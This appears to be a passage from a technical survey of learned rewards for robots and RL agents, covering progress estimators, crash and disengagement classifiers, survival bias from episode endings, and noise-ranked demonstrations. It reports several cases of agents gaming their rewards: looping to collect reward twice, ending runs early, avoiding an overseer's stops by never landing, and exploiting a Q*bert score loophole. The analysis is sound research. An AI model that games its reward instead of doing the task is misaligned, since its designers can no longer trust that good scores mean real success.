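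### Steps to a goal

A robot has no byte that records its progress, so later methods had to learn a measure of progress from camera images or other sensor readings. Dynamical distance learning, which Hartikainen and colleagues proposed in 2019, takes its labels from the agent's own runs. If one state comes 12 steps before another, the distance from the first to the second is labeled 12. A network trained on many such pairs can predict how many steps the policy usually takes to get from any state to any other. The reward is the negative of the predicted distance to a goal.

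This method uses time without assuming that later is better, so a failed run is as usable as a successful one. Someone still has to choose the goal, and in one version a person picks out preferred states. The learned distances also depend on the policy that produced the runs. If the robot wanders for 200 steps between two places that are 10 steps apart, the network learns a distance of 200 steps.

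Value-Implicit Pre-training (VIP), which dates from 2022, learns from videos with no recorded actions. *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards* (Biza, Weng and colleagues, 2024) describes its training. The last few frames of each video serve as goals, and a network scores how similar any other frame is to the goal. Training raises the score of the first frame but penalises any frame whose score is too high given the discounted score of the next frame. This is close to the rule for updating values, with the end of the video in place of a reward. Biza and colleagues interpret the score in their version, once rescaled, as roughly γⁿ, where n is the number of steps left. With γ = 0.98, that gives 0.82 at 10 steps from the goal and 0.36 at 50. The reward is the change in score from one frame to the next.

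Agents trained on the score tend to find states that score highly but are easier to reach than the real goal. Biza and colleagues show a robot arm in the same pose as in the goal image, but without the block it was supposed to pick up. VIP scores the image highly because every video it learned from ended with the arm in that pose and the block in the gripper, so it did not learn to distinguish reaching the pose from holding the block. Simply training VIP further on the new data did not fix this.

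Their remedy adds an outcome signal by using the last frames of failed attempts as negative examples, which the network learns to score as unlike the goal. Agents using this reward solved about twice as many tasks as those using the earlier reward-learning methods in the comparison. On real robots, they learned the tasks in one to two hours, while agents rewarded only for success did not learn them.

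### PROGRESSOR

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PROGRESSOR*, trained a network to estimate how far along a task is, given pictures of its beginning and its end. Training starts with videos of experts. The program draws three frames from a video, at positions i, j and g in order, and treats the first as the start and the last as the goal. The label for the middle frame is

y = (j − i) / (g − i).

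For frames 20, 50 and 120, for example, the label is 0.3. The network receives the three images but not their positions. It predicts a normal distribution with a mean μ and a spread, so it can represent uncertainty when the camera moves or a motion repeats.

The reward for a robot's current image is then

r = μ − 0.4 H,

where H is the entropy of the predicted distribution, a measure that grows with its spread. Two images with the same estimated progress can therefore get different rewards if the network is less certain about one of them.

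So far the network has seen only expert videos, but a robot that is still learning soon produces images that no expert would. Ayalew and colleagues handle this with a step they call push-back. While the robot practises, they train the network to output 0.9 times its current estimate for frames from the robot's recent attempts. They also keep training it on the expert videos with their original labels.

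The two kinds of training conflict only on images that both the experts and the robot produce. In a simple case where both kinds count equally, the estimate for such an image settles at 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent, of its expert label. An image that only the robot produces has no expert label to counter the push-back, and ten rounds would cut its estimate to about 35 per cent of its starting value. In practice the separation is less clean, because a network also generalises between similar images. Push-back also doesn't check whether an unfamiliar image is bad, so a better way of doing the task would lose score just as a mistake would.

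Ayalew and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks with a robot arm, using 100 expert runs per task and 1.5 million practice steps. It got higher returns than five other methods at opening a drawer and using a hammer after a tenth of the practice. It also did well at opening a door and inserting a peg, where nearly all the others failed. Push-back helped most on the door and hammer tasks. On the task that sounds easiest, reaching for a point, the robot succeeded early and then got worse, probably because push-back kept penalising behaviour that already looked like the expert's, according to Ayalew and colleagues.

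A second experiment comes closer to learning from bad data. Ayalew and colleagues trained the network on about 1.29 million frames of people working in kitchens, then froze it and used it to score runs of a real robot arm. Each of four tasks had 20 successful runs and 20 failures, in which the robot, for instance, missed a drawer handle by a few centimetres or stopped pushing a block halfway. The policy learned by imitation, but actions in frames with higher estimated progress counted for more. On average it beat both plain imitation and policies that used three other visual scores, including VIP, most clearly on opening the drawer and pushing the block. The network learned its score only from the videos of people, who mostly completed their tasks, and the robot's failures supplied no time labels.

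### Detours, waiting and cycles

Ayalew and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes steady progress, which may not hold for every task. Waiting is the simplest exception. For example, in a 100-frame demonstration, the arm might stay still from frame 30 to frame 70 while a kettle boils. The images are identical, but their labels run from 0.3 to 0.7. A network given one image at a time can only output the average, 0.5, so progress appears to jump when the arm stops and again when it starts. A network given the whole video so far can fit the labels exactly by counting frames, but it would then reward an agent for standing still anywhere.

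Some newer models are designed to avoid this shortcut. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called ReWiND that marks only the first frame with its position, so that the network can't read the time from the input. Another method, GVL, shuffles the frames before asking a general vision-language model how complete the task is in each one.

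Detours cause a different error. A robot that has gripped a cup badly may need to let go and back away before it tries again. A score based on similarity to the goal image falls when the robot backs away, while a score learned from time labels can rise, whether or not backing away helps. The second level of Super Mario Bros. presents a similar problem, with four coins on a ledge that leads nowhere. Early versions of playfun took the coins and then jumped against the wall until time ran out. After Murphy corrected the weights, Mario came back down once he had the coins.

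Cycles are harder, because a score that depends only on the current image cannot keep rising through a loop that ends where it began. A robot stirring a pot, for example, sees the same images on every turn. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a robot packs several objects, the first and second grasps can look nearly identical although they belong to different stages. If the grasps come 0.2 and 0.7 of the way through the task, a network without memory will predict about 0.45 for both.

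How the score becomes a reward also matters. If the reward is the change in score, as with VIP, a complete loop earns zero total reward when γ = 1. PROGRESSOR uses the score itself as the reward at each step, so an agent circling near the goal can keep earning reward. Biza and colleagues warn that using the score directly may trap an agent in endless loops.

In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the network a memory of earlier frames. Their model, REMORA, predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress, so two possible stages produce two peaks instead of one average. It then picks the peak closest to its previous estimate. They tested it on a robot that picks up medicine bottles, scans them and puts them in a basket, where 25 of the 120 test runs contained a mistake. The average error was 3.3 percentage points of progress,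 compared with 6.0 when the model took the median of the same predictions.

The comparison with an earlier model, SARM, was much closer. SARM's error was 3.5 points, and it put the moments of a run in the right order slightly more often. Both models also learned from annotations of stages and mistakes, so neither relied on time alone. During a mistake, Wang and colleagues make the target fall at the rate it was rising before, or more slowly if it would otherwise drop below zero. This convention is reasonable, but no one measured how much progress is lost when a bottle is dropped. They have not yet used the estimates to train a robot.

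### When work comes undone

Time labels keep increasing even when dropping a bottle undoes earlier work. A common fix is to play successful videos backwards and label them with decreasing progress. But a dropped object doesn't move like a reversed video of a hand picking it up, so the network may learn to recognise reversed video instead of accidents.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 scoring models on 1,117 videos of real robots, labeled to show which parts of the task are complete at each moment. They included a control whose only input is elapsed time. The table gives two measures for some of the models. The first is how closely the scores follow elapsed time on successful runs, which is a common test. The second combines the share of real setbacks a model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

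| Scoring model | Agreement with time | Detection of setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.000 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.214 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, shown frames in order | 0.929 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown frames in order | 0.898 | 0.366 |

The clock gets a perfect score on the common test and detects nothing, so a high score there is very weak evidence that a model understands the task. Liang and colleagues also looked at runs that had setbacks or ended unfinished. On most of these, nearly two thirds of the models followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. In one video, a robot putting books away knocks over the shelf. Five of the nine models they plotted lowered their scores, but VLAC-Cut and PRIMO-R1 ended higher than before.

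The same models were better at judging how a run ended. Among runs of the same task, the three best models picked the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would be right less than half the time. Engineers can already use such a score to filter recordings. Training a policy on the score at every step is riskier, because the policy will learn to reach states that look late in a run without making progress on the task.

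In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how much that harms training. They kept time labels for smooth successful runs and added comparisons from runs in which something went wrong. If a cup slips from the gripper, for example, the frames after the drop must score lower than the frame before it, but nobody has to specify by how much. They then trained policies on four simulated tasks with different versions of the score and averaged the success rate over all of training.

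| Labels used for the score | Average success during training |
|---|---|
| Time labels only | 19.6% |
| Time labels and preferences between whole runs | 19.4% |
| Time labels and comparisons within runs | 36.7% |

Preferences between whole runs made no difference, presumably because knowing that one run was better does not reveal when the other went wrong. The version that used only comparisons within runs put moments before and after a setback in the right order 59 per cent of the time, more often than any other version, but its scores varied by only about 0.002 over a run, far too little to guide a policy. Rankings do not determine the scale of the scores, but the time labels do. The combined version still got the order right only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for time labels alone.

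On real robots, Nie and colleagues gave each method 30 minutes of training. The full system succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts at three tasks that involve inserting a plug or similar part, compared with 37.8 per cent for Robometer and about 23 per cent for a reward given only for success. The full system used five good and five flawed runs of each task. A person marked the events in the flawed runs, which took about a minute per task, and both GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators labelled the larger training set. The method needs much less human time than comparing thousands of clips, but a person or a model still has to judge from the recording that something went wrong.

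## Crashes, falls and episode endings as the outcome

A drone's accelerometer registers the jolt when it hits a wall, so nobody has to watch a recording to identify the crash. Crashes and falls are therefore easy to collect as outcome signals, and a poor policy produces plenty of them. Each also has a timestamp, so engineers know roughly when a run went wrong. The difficulty is that such an event usually ends the run, and the way runs end can reveal a good deal about the task.

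### From an event to a score

To turn an event into a score, engineers choose a window of H steps and label every step in the log:

y_t = 1 if the event follows within H steps, and 0 otherwise.

A classifier learns to predict the label from the state, and its output p(s) is the estimated probability that the event is near. The policy then trains on

r′ = r − λ p(s′),

where r is the reward the task already has, s′ is the next state and λ sets the size of the penalty.

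Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues used this recipe in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) to stop agents from forgetting disasters they had learned to avoid. Once an agent avoids a disaster, it stops producing examples of it, the old examples drop out of its memory, and it eventually repeats the mistake. Lipton and colleagues kept the steps before each disaster in a separate store and drew half of the classifier's training examples from it. In the Atari games, they counted every lost life as a disaster.

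They also proved a bound on how much the penalty can reduce performance. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the classifier is perfect, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in labelled danger. Training with the penalty then lowers average reward per step by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.005. A robot that has to park against a wall spends much more of its time a few steps from a collision, so ε is larger and the bound is much weaker.

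The window length H also matters. Lipton and colleagues found that a short window did not help, because the classifier predicted the disaster only when it was already unavoidable. A longer window gives more warning but makes the outcome harder to predict from an image. *Collision Replay* (2021) trained classifiers to tell from an image whether a collision was within K steps. Their F1 score, which penalizes both missed collisions and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, fell from 0.85 at K = 2 to 0.62 at K = 8. A network trained to predict the number of steps to the collision did slightly better at every K, scoring 0.66 at K = 8, and did not require choosing a window.

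In the courier log example, H = 2 and the classifier's only input is the type of floor. Run A ended at the time limit, so all its labels are 0. The other three runs ended in falls, so the last two steps of each are labelled 1. These six steps are 5 of the 26 clear steps and the only flower-bed step. The classifier therefore gives a clear step a danger of 0.19 and a flower-bed step a danger of 1. The flower-bed step now gets the largest penalty, although time labels gave it the top score because it came last.

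If the penalty is the whole reward, however, the robot does best by falling as soon as possible, because each step adds a penalty and the penalties stop when it falls. With λ = 1, run A totals −1.92, run B −1.15 and run C −0.58, so run C, which fell after three steps, scores higher than run A, which never fell. Adding 0.5 for each step reverses this. The totals become 3.08 for A, 1.85 for B, 1.65 for D and 0.92 for C, which happens to match the designers' own order. Adding 0.1 would not have been enough. The probabilities come from the log, but a person has to choose a per-step bonus large enough to favor staying upright.

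### Crashing a drone 11,500 times

*Learning to Fly by Crashing* (Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta, 2017) applied the event classifier to a cheap hobby drone with a protective hull. The drone took off, flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point and picked another direction. It did this in 20 indoor environments over 40 hours of flight. Gandhi and colleagues then trained a first policy on these crashes and used it to collect harder examples.

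Accelerometer readings showed when each collision happened. Gandhi and colleagues labelled a set number of steps at the start of each flight as safe and a set number at the end as unsafe, and discarded the middle. They trained a network to predict from one camera image whether flying straight ahead was safe. To steer, the program also ran the network on the left and right parts of the image. If the network predicted that flying straight ahead was safe, the drone flew forward and turned towards the safer side. Otherwise, it stopped and turned until the network predicted that the way ahead was safe.

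The table gives the average distance before a collision, in metres, over five flights in each place. The depth method steers by a network's estimate of how far away things are. The human pilots saw only the drone's camera image.

| Place | Best straight line | Depth method | Crash classifier | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass door | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
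| Building entrance | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Hallway | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Hallway with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| Hall with right-angled turns | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

The office floor and the entrance were also in the training data, but the other four test places were new. The classifier beat the depth method in all six, partly because the depth method tends to miss glass and misjudge the distance to blank walls, while the classifier's training data included crashes into both. The classifier beat the human pilots only in the two hallways.

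The classifier doesn't reward the drone for making progress. The drone flies forward because Gandhi and colleagues wrote a controller with a forward speed. They also chose the threshold for turning and the number of steps to label. A drone that spins on the spot never crashes, which would have made the time before a collision a poor measure of flying, so they ended any test flight that went into small loops.

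### Collisions, bumps and a set of weights

In *BADGR*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) trained a network to predict a four-wheeled robot's position, whether it would collide and whether the ground would be bumpy, given a camera image and a planned sequence of actions. The robot collected data by driving at random for 34 hours in an urban area and 8 hours off road. Its commands changed gradually, because independent random commands would mostly have cancelled out and sent it straight ahead.

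The labels came from sensors, using definitions that people chose. In town, any obstacle that a laser scanner detected close by counted as a collision, so the robot did not have to hit other people's property. Off road, the scanner also detected grass as an obstacle, and the town definition would have taught the robot to avoid tall grass that it could easily drive through. Kahn and colleagues instead used a motion sensor to detect when the robot got stuck. Ground counted as bumpy when the robot's rotation exceeded a threshold.

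When the robot plans a route, each predicted step has a cost of

c + α_pos [(1 − c) θ/π + c] + α_bump [(1 − c) b + c].

Here c and b are the predicted collision and bumpiness, and θ is the angle between the predicted position and the goal. The two weights α set how much reaching the goal and a smooth ride count. If a collision is predicted with certainty, c is 1 and every term takes its maximum, so the robot can't lower the bumpiness term by crashing before it reaches the bumps.

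A person chose the weights, the formula and the GPS position of the goal. The robot reached the goal in all 25 urban test runs, with an average bumpiness of 8.7. Without the bumpiness term, it also reached the goal every time, but average bumpiness was 15.0. The network could predict bumps in both cases, and the difference came from whether the planner took them into account. No one instructed the robot to drive on paved paths, but it learned that they were smoother and took them. People also had to rescue the robot during data collection when it flipped over.

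### When the event is a person taking over

A disengagement is the moment when a human monitor switches off a robot's autonomy and takes control. Companies that test self-driving vehicles already count them. In *LaND* (2020), the same three researchers, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, used disengagements as training data. Their robot drove along 17.4 km of sidewalk in 6 hours while a person followed with a remote control. The log has 1,926 disengagements, about one every 9 metres.

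A network learned to predict, from the current image and the next H actions, the probability d of being disengaged at each of those steps. The planner picks the actions with the lowest cost

Σ d + α · (squared difference between the chosen heading and the goal heading).

There were no junctions on the test routes, so Kahn and colleagues set α to 0. The robot's only objective was then to avoid disengagements, which for the courier would have made an early fall attractive. LaND avoids this problem through its labels. If a disengagement occurs before the end of the H steps, LaND assigns random actions to the remaining steps and labels them as disengaged too. In a plan of 8 steps, a disengagement predicted with certainty at step 3 therefore counts as 6 disengaged steps instead of 1. The robot also couldn't avoid disengagements by standing still, because the planner controlled only its heading.

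On 2.3 km of new sidewalk, LaND averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements. A policy that imitated the logged driving averaged 13.4 metres. The method Kendall and colleagues used for their car, here given a reward of −1 for each disengagement and 0 otherwise, averaged 2.0 metres. The comparison with their method is a little unfair, since it was designed to collect its own data as it learned and here had to learn from a fixed log. In a separate test on 1.3 km of sidewalk, LaND improved from 101.2 to 218.3 metres between disengagements after training on its own first attempt at the same route.

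Kahn and colleagues point out that the method requires no knowledge of the task, because the disengagements specify it. But the person with the remote control did know the task, and took over when the robot hit an obstacle, entered the street or turned into a driveway. Turning into a driveway does not damage the robot, so that label records the person's judgement of where the robot should drive.

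People also take over for reasons other than danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks, and they tended to intervene when the robot stopped making progress. Their corrections were better than the robot's own action in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of cases. A classifier trained on such takeovers would learn a mixture of "about to fail" and "too slow for this supervisor". Researchers still find takeovers useful enough to predict, and the system in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) estimates their probability alongside the reward while it trains a robot hand.

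### What the length of a run gives away

Someone has to decide when a run should stop, even if a sensor triggers the stop. Designers usually end a run early because the robot has failed or finished the task. The length of a run is therefore evidence of how well it went, and a learning method can learn to use that evidence without learning anything about the behaviour itself.

The courier's runs A, D, B and C last 10, 8, 6 and 3 steps and cover 10, 9, 6 and 3 metres. The number of steps ranks the runs in the same order as distance, so a reward of 1 for every step puts all six pairs in the right order. But a robot that stands still for 10 steps gets a total of 10, the same as run A, and delivers nothing. The least-squares fit has the same flaw if its score depends only on the floor, because a step spent standing on clear floor still scores 1. None of the four runs contains a step without movement,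 so no fit to them could show the difference between moving and standing still.

A fitted score can thus look successful because of where the runs ended. The documentation of imitation, a software library of reward-learning and imitation algorithms, describes this problem under the title "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful", using two standard test problems as examples. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and the run ends when the pole falls, so any constant positive reward teaches it to balance. In MountainCar, the run ends when an underpowered car reaches the top of a hill, so any constant negative reward teaches it to get there quickly. A method only has to learn the sign of the reward to succeed on these problems, so its success is weak evidence of how it would perform on a task where failure does not end the run.

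### Good scores from rewards that learned nothing

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed how far a constant can go. They studied generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which trains a network D to tell an expert's steps from the agent's and rewards the agent for steps that D takes to be the expert's. A common form of the reward is

r = −log(1 − D),

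which is never negative. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every step, so that the reward was always 0.69, and used no demonstrations at all. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed a policy that copied the expert's actions directly.

This tendency to stay alive whatever the reward has learned is called survival bias, and it hurts performance on tasks the agent is supposed to finish. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to a goal. With γ = 0.99 and the values a fully trained D would give, the expert's route has a return of 1.78. An agent that goes back to the first state once before finishing gets 2.44. The step back earns nothing, but it lets the agent collect the reward for the first step twice. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach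 a block as quickly as possible, agents trained with this reward failed completely, even with 600 expert demonstrations.

A reward that is always negative has the opposite effect, as with the courier's danger penalty. Kostrikov and colleagues note that the reward r = log(D) makes agents end their runs early in tasks that reward survival. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) found something similar when one version of a fear signal, meant to keep an agent safe, gave a small negative reward at every step. This penalized staying alive, and the agent's runs got shorter.

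*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave et al., 2020) uses a pair of tiny tasks to separate this bias from real learning. In both, the agent can move between two states for up to 10 steps or go to a third state that ends the run. Every step is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first task and did worse than random in the second, while a third implementation did the reverse. All three are supposed to be the same algorithm, so someone comparing them on ordinary tasks could easily have concluded that one was better at imitation.

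Freire and colleagues also tested the preference method of Christiano and colleagues, using the true reward to make the comparisons. Its results on the two tasks ranged from random to perfect. The implementation compared fragments of equal length, which removed the only information available here, the length of the runs. Every step had the same reward, so all the fragments tied. The network kept the reward it had started with, and the random sign of that reward decided whether the agent stayed or left.

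Curiosity research has the same problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested agents in 54 environments, rewarding them only for surprise. They observed that a reward of +1 for each step alive is enough for a high score in some Atari games, such as Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air to break bricks. They therefore removed the end-of-episode signal, which made dying an ordinary transition back to the start of the game. They compared two versions of the agent across the full set of Atari games, and the better one still beat random play in 75 per cent of them.

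The agents avoided dying even after Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal. Dying sent them back to the opening of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. The reset therefore still acted as a penalty, because the familiar opening earned them little curiosity reward.

*Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (Li, 2026) tests an agent that has to work out its own reward from its sensor readings. The test environments hide the reward but still report when a run ends. On CartPole, the agent averaged a score of 243, compared with 81 for an agent rewarded for prediction errors and 9 for one with no reward. The zero-reward agent is a weak control for the signal from run endings, because it gains nothing from keeping the pole up. A constant reward of +1 would be a much stricter control. The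 prediction-error agent's 81 may also be partly survival bias, since errors are never negative. D-REX, a ranking method covered in the next section, was compared with a constant reward.

### Runs of fixed length

The usual remedy is to make every run equally long. If the robot falls, the simulator keeps running and logs the robot on the floor until the time is up. Any constant reward then gives every run the same total, so it can't rank the runs or train a policy. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes so that the agent could learn the task only from human feedback. The imitation library now stops with an error if someone trains GAIL or a preference method on runs of varying length, unless they switch the check off.

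For the courier, run C becomes 3 clear steps followed by 7 steps on the floor. Its distance is still 3 metres, so least squares gives a step on the floor a score of 0. The constant reward now totals 10 for every run, so it gives each pair a probability of one half. A reward that ranks the runs correctly must distinguish a moving robot from a fallen one.

Training still doesn't require the network to distinguish a moving robot from a standing one. The longer log contains fallen robots but no upright, motionless ones, so the network might assign 0 to any motionless robot or treat standing as a clear step. Fixing the episode length doesn't help with the flowers either. Someone also has to choose the length, and a reset can itself carry information, as it did for Burda and colleagues.

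According to the library's documentation, early endings also speed up training, because the agent wastes less time in situations where its actions no longer matter. A simulated robot can continue for another thousand steps after a fall with only some extra computation, but a real drone with a broken rotor can't collect any more useful data. LaND's extra disengaged steps are an easy substitute, since they fill in the missing part of the plan without anyone having to record it.

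Kostrikov and colleagues proposed a different fix, which keeps the variable lengths but learns a reward for the state after the end. Most implementations implicitly set this reward to 0. The learned reward can be positive or negative depending on whether the expert's runs end there. With this change, their method quickly learned the robot-arm tasks. The fix removes the algorithm's bias but leaves the information in the endings, which all methods can then exploit equally, according to the imitation documentation. It is therefore suitable for building a robot, but it doesn't help determine which method learns rewards best.

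### Using endings openly

Most of these objections concern tests in which success comes from how episodes end but is attributed to the learned reward. An engineer who wants a robot to stay upright has no reason to discard a reliable record of its falls. Even the library's warning allows the use of such information when the ending condition is trivial and the task is hard. For example, ending episodes when a robot falls gives it only a little help in learning to solve a Rubik's cube. The documentation's only request is that researchers disclose this help.

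Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, treat the ending as a message to decode. Their agent has an ordinary reward, but an observer, such as an uncomfortable passenger in a self-driving car, can stop it at any time. Each action has a hidden cost to the observer. If C is the total cost so far, the probability of a stop at the next moment is

1 / (1 + exp(b − C)).

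With b = 4, the observer has a 1.8 per cent chance of stopping an agent that has made no mistakes at each step, and this chance rises to 50 per cent when the accumulated costs reach 4. Costs can be negative, so good driving can offset earlier mistakes.

The agent can estimate the costs because it learns from the steps the observer allows as well as from the stops. A run that is stopped at step 200 provides 199 examples of allowed steps and one of a stop. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated cost of an action shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it, so four times as many tries halve the error. The estimate is poor where a stop is almost certain or almost impossible, because a slightly higher cost then barely changes the chance of a stop. In a driving game, their method did better than simply penalising the agent for being stopped,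 including in tests on stops made by people.

Ignoring how soon a run ended can also mislead an agent. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, examined a method that teaches robots to reach goals by treating the states they later reached as examples of success. It gives the same total weight to what follows an action whether the robot falls 10 steps later or carries on for 500. The robots learned to rush at the goal and fall over once they got there. Li and colleagues instead weight each example by 1 − γ^L, where L is the number of steps left before the fall. At γ = 0.99, that is 0.096 for 10 steps and 0.993 for 500. They also add a term that favours actions with a better chance of survival. The only extra information needed is one bit marking whether a run ended in failure, and a run that reaches the time limit counts as survival. In all 12 simulated robot tasks, the robots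 spent at least as long at the goal, and clearly longer in nine.

Each of these methods uses the ending alongside some other specification of the task. When an agent's only task is to avoid an ending, what it learns depends on how much the ending rules out. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies a supervisor who can only press an emergency stop. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy is never stopped, but if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, almost any policy avoids being stopped. In the paper's example, the supervisor stops a simulated lander when it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground and never landed.

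One solution starts from an existing policy that is imperfect but has some skill at landing. The agent gets −1 for each stop and a penalty for departing from the old policy, so it changes its behaviour mainly where needed to avoid stops. The agent trained this way lands. The method requires such a starting policy, which a log of random motion would not provide.

Walking robots have the same problem. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that a policy trained from scratch tends to stop in front of the hardest obstacles, such as stepping stones and balance beams, to avoid falling. Engineers commonly add a reward for reaching a position, but this robot had no odometry to measure its position.

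Engineers can also write the missing requirement into the rules for ending a run. *GeCCo* (2025) trains a legged robot to place its feet on a series of targets, and gives a bonus for staying alive twice the weight of the main task reward. The robot could get a high reward by standing still if the run continued, so the designers end the run when the robot's body touches something or when it goes 8 seconds without reaching the next stage.

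## Ranking behaviour by how much noise was added

Engineers can rank runs without a judge or a measured outcome if they know how each run was produced. A run from late in an agent's training is probably better than one from the start. A run in which a program replaced half of the robot's actions with random ones is probably worse than one with no random actions added. Both rankings take almost no effort, but they depend on a guess about the agent that can be wrong.

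### Ranking a learner's runs by date

In its main experiments, T-REX ranked its bad runs by their true returns. For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues gave it 12 runs from successive stages of an agent's training. They hid the on-screen score and number of lives so that the network could not use them. The new policy beat the best of the 12 runs in seven games. In Breakout it scored 221.3, against 32 for the best run. In Hero, a maze game with several objectives, it scored 0, against 13,235 for the best run. In Pong it did slightly better than the best run, but the fitted reward was higher for long games that neither side clearly won.

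They then repeated the robot experiments, but ranked the runs by when the learner had produced them, assuming that later runs were better. The table gives the distance travelled under each policy.

| Runs supplied | Best run supplied | T-REX, ranked by true return | T-REX, ranked by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
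| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

In most rows, ranking by date worked about as well as ranking by true return. Both rankings failed with the 40 Ant runs, so errors in the dates can't fully explain that failure. However, the learner improved only because it was training on the true reward, so the date stood in for an outcome that someone had already defined. Ranking by date would be more useful for a learner whose goal nobody has written down, such as a person practising a skill, but this experiment did not include such a learner.

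### Making worse runs on purpose

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for a learner that improves. Its method, D-REX, starts from a few unranked runs of a mediocre policy. A network first learns to copy that policy. One run of 1,000 steps was enough for each robot task, and each Atari game needed 10 runs.

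The program then lets the copy act, but at every step, with probability ε, it replaces the copy's action with a random one. It made 100 synthetic runs per task, with 5 at each of 20 noise levels on the robots and 20 at each of 5 levels on the games. Every run is ranked above all runs with more noise. T-REX fits a reward to excerpts from the ranked runs, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a new policy on that reward. Nobody has to measure how a run turned out, but the copy has to act in the environment, so an old log is not enough by itself.

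The fit gives a low score to whatever becomes more common as the noise increases. Suppose the courier robot's copy steps on a flower bed once in 10 steps, while a random action does so half the time. If we ignore falls, a 10-step run contains 1 + 4ε bed steps on average, so the fit scores bed steps below clear steps. This matches the designers' view, although no instrument recorded the damage to the flowers. The robot already tended to avoid the beds, and D-REX learned that tendency.

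D-REX assumes that the original runs are better than those of a purely random policy, and that adding noise to the copy makes it steadily worse until it is no better than random.

The paper's Theorem 1 gives a condition under which the new policy is certain to beat the original runs on average. It assumes that the fitted score is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. Let E be the largest error in the fitted score at any state, J(π*) the true return of the best policy, and J(D) the average true return of the original runs. The condition is

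J(π*) − J(D) > Δ + 2E / (1 − γ).

The left side is the regret of the original runs. Δ is the largest difference between the best policy and the new one in the discounted total of any single feature, so it is small if the two policies visit much the same states. At γ = 0.99, the last term is 200E, so an error of 0.1 requires the original runs to fall more than 20 short of the best policy's return. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 100, so an error of 0.5 makes the condition impossible to meet.

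A bad demonstrator makes the condition easier to satisfy because it leaves more room for improvement. But the theorem applies to any fitted score, so it gives no reason to think that ranking by noise produces an accurate one. The paper also shows that each correct comparison removes about half of the remaining wrong reward functions, so seven remove 99 per cent, if the comparisons are drawn at random from all possible pairs of runs. D-REX's comparisons are not drawn this way, because they only compare one policy with noisier versions of itself, so this result doesn't show that ranking by noise works either.

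### What D-REX achieved

Brown and colleagues used the true returns to check whether noise made the copies worse. On two simulated robots and seven Atari games, performance fell almost steadily as noise increased, until it reached the level of random play. They then trained new policies on the fitted rewards. The last column of the table shows a control, run only on the games, in which the agent received a reward of 1 for every step.

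| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 | not run |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 972.9 | not run |
| Beam Rider | 2,216.0 | 7,220.0 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 59.0 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134.0 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14.0 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850.0 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 720.0 | 801.0 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930.0 | 1,122.5 | 624.0 |

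D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where it did much worse than the demonstrations. The HalfCheetah result is especially good because the copy averaged only −115.9, far below the run it was copying. In Q*bert, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. This counts as success because the experiment treats the game's score as the true reward.

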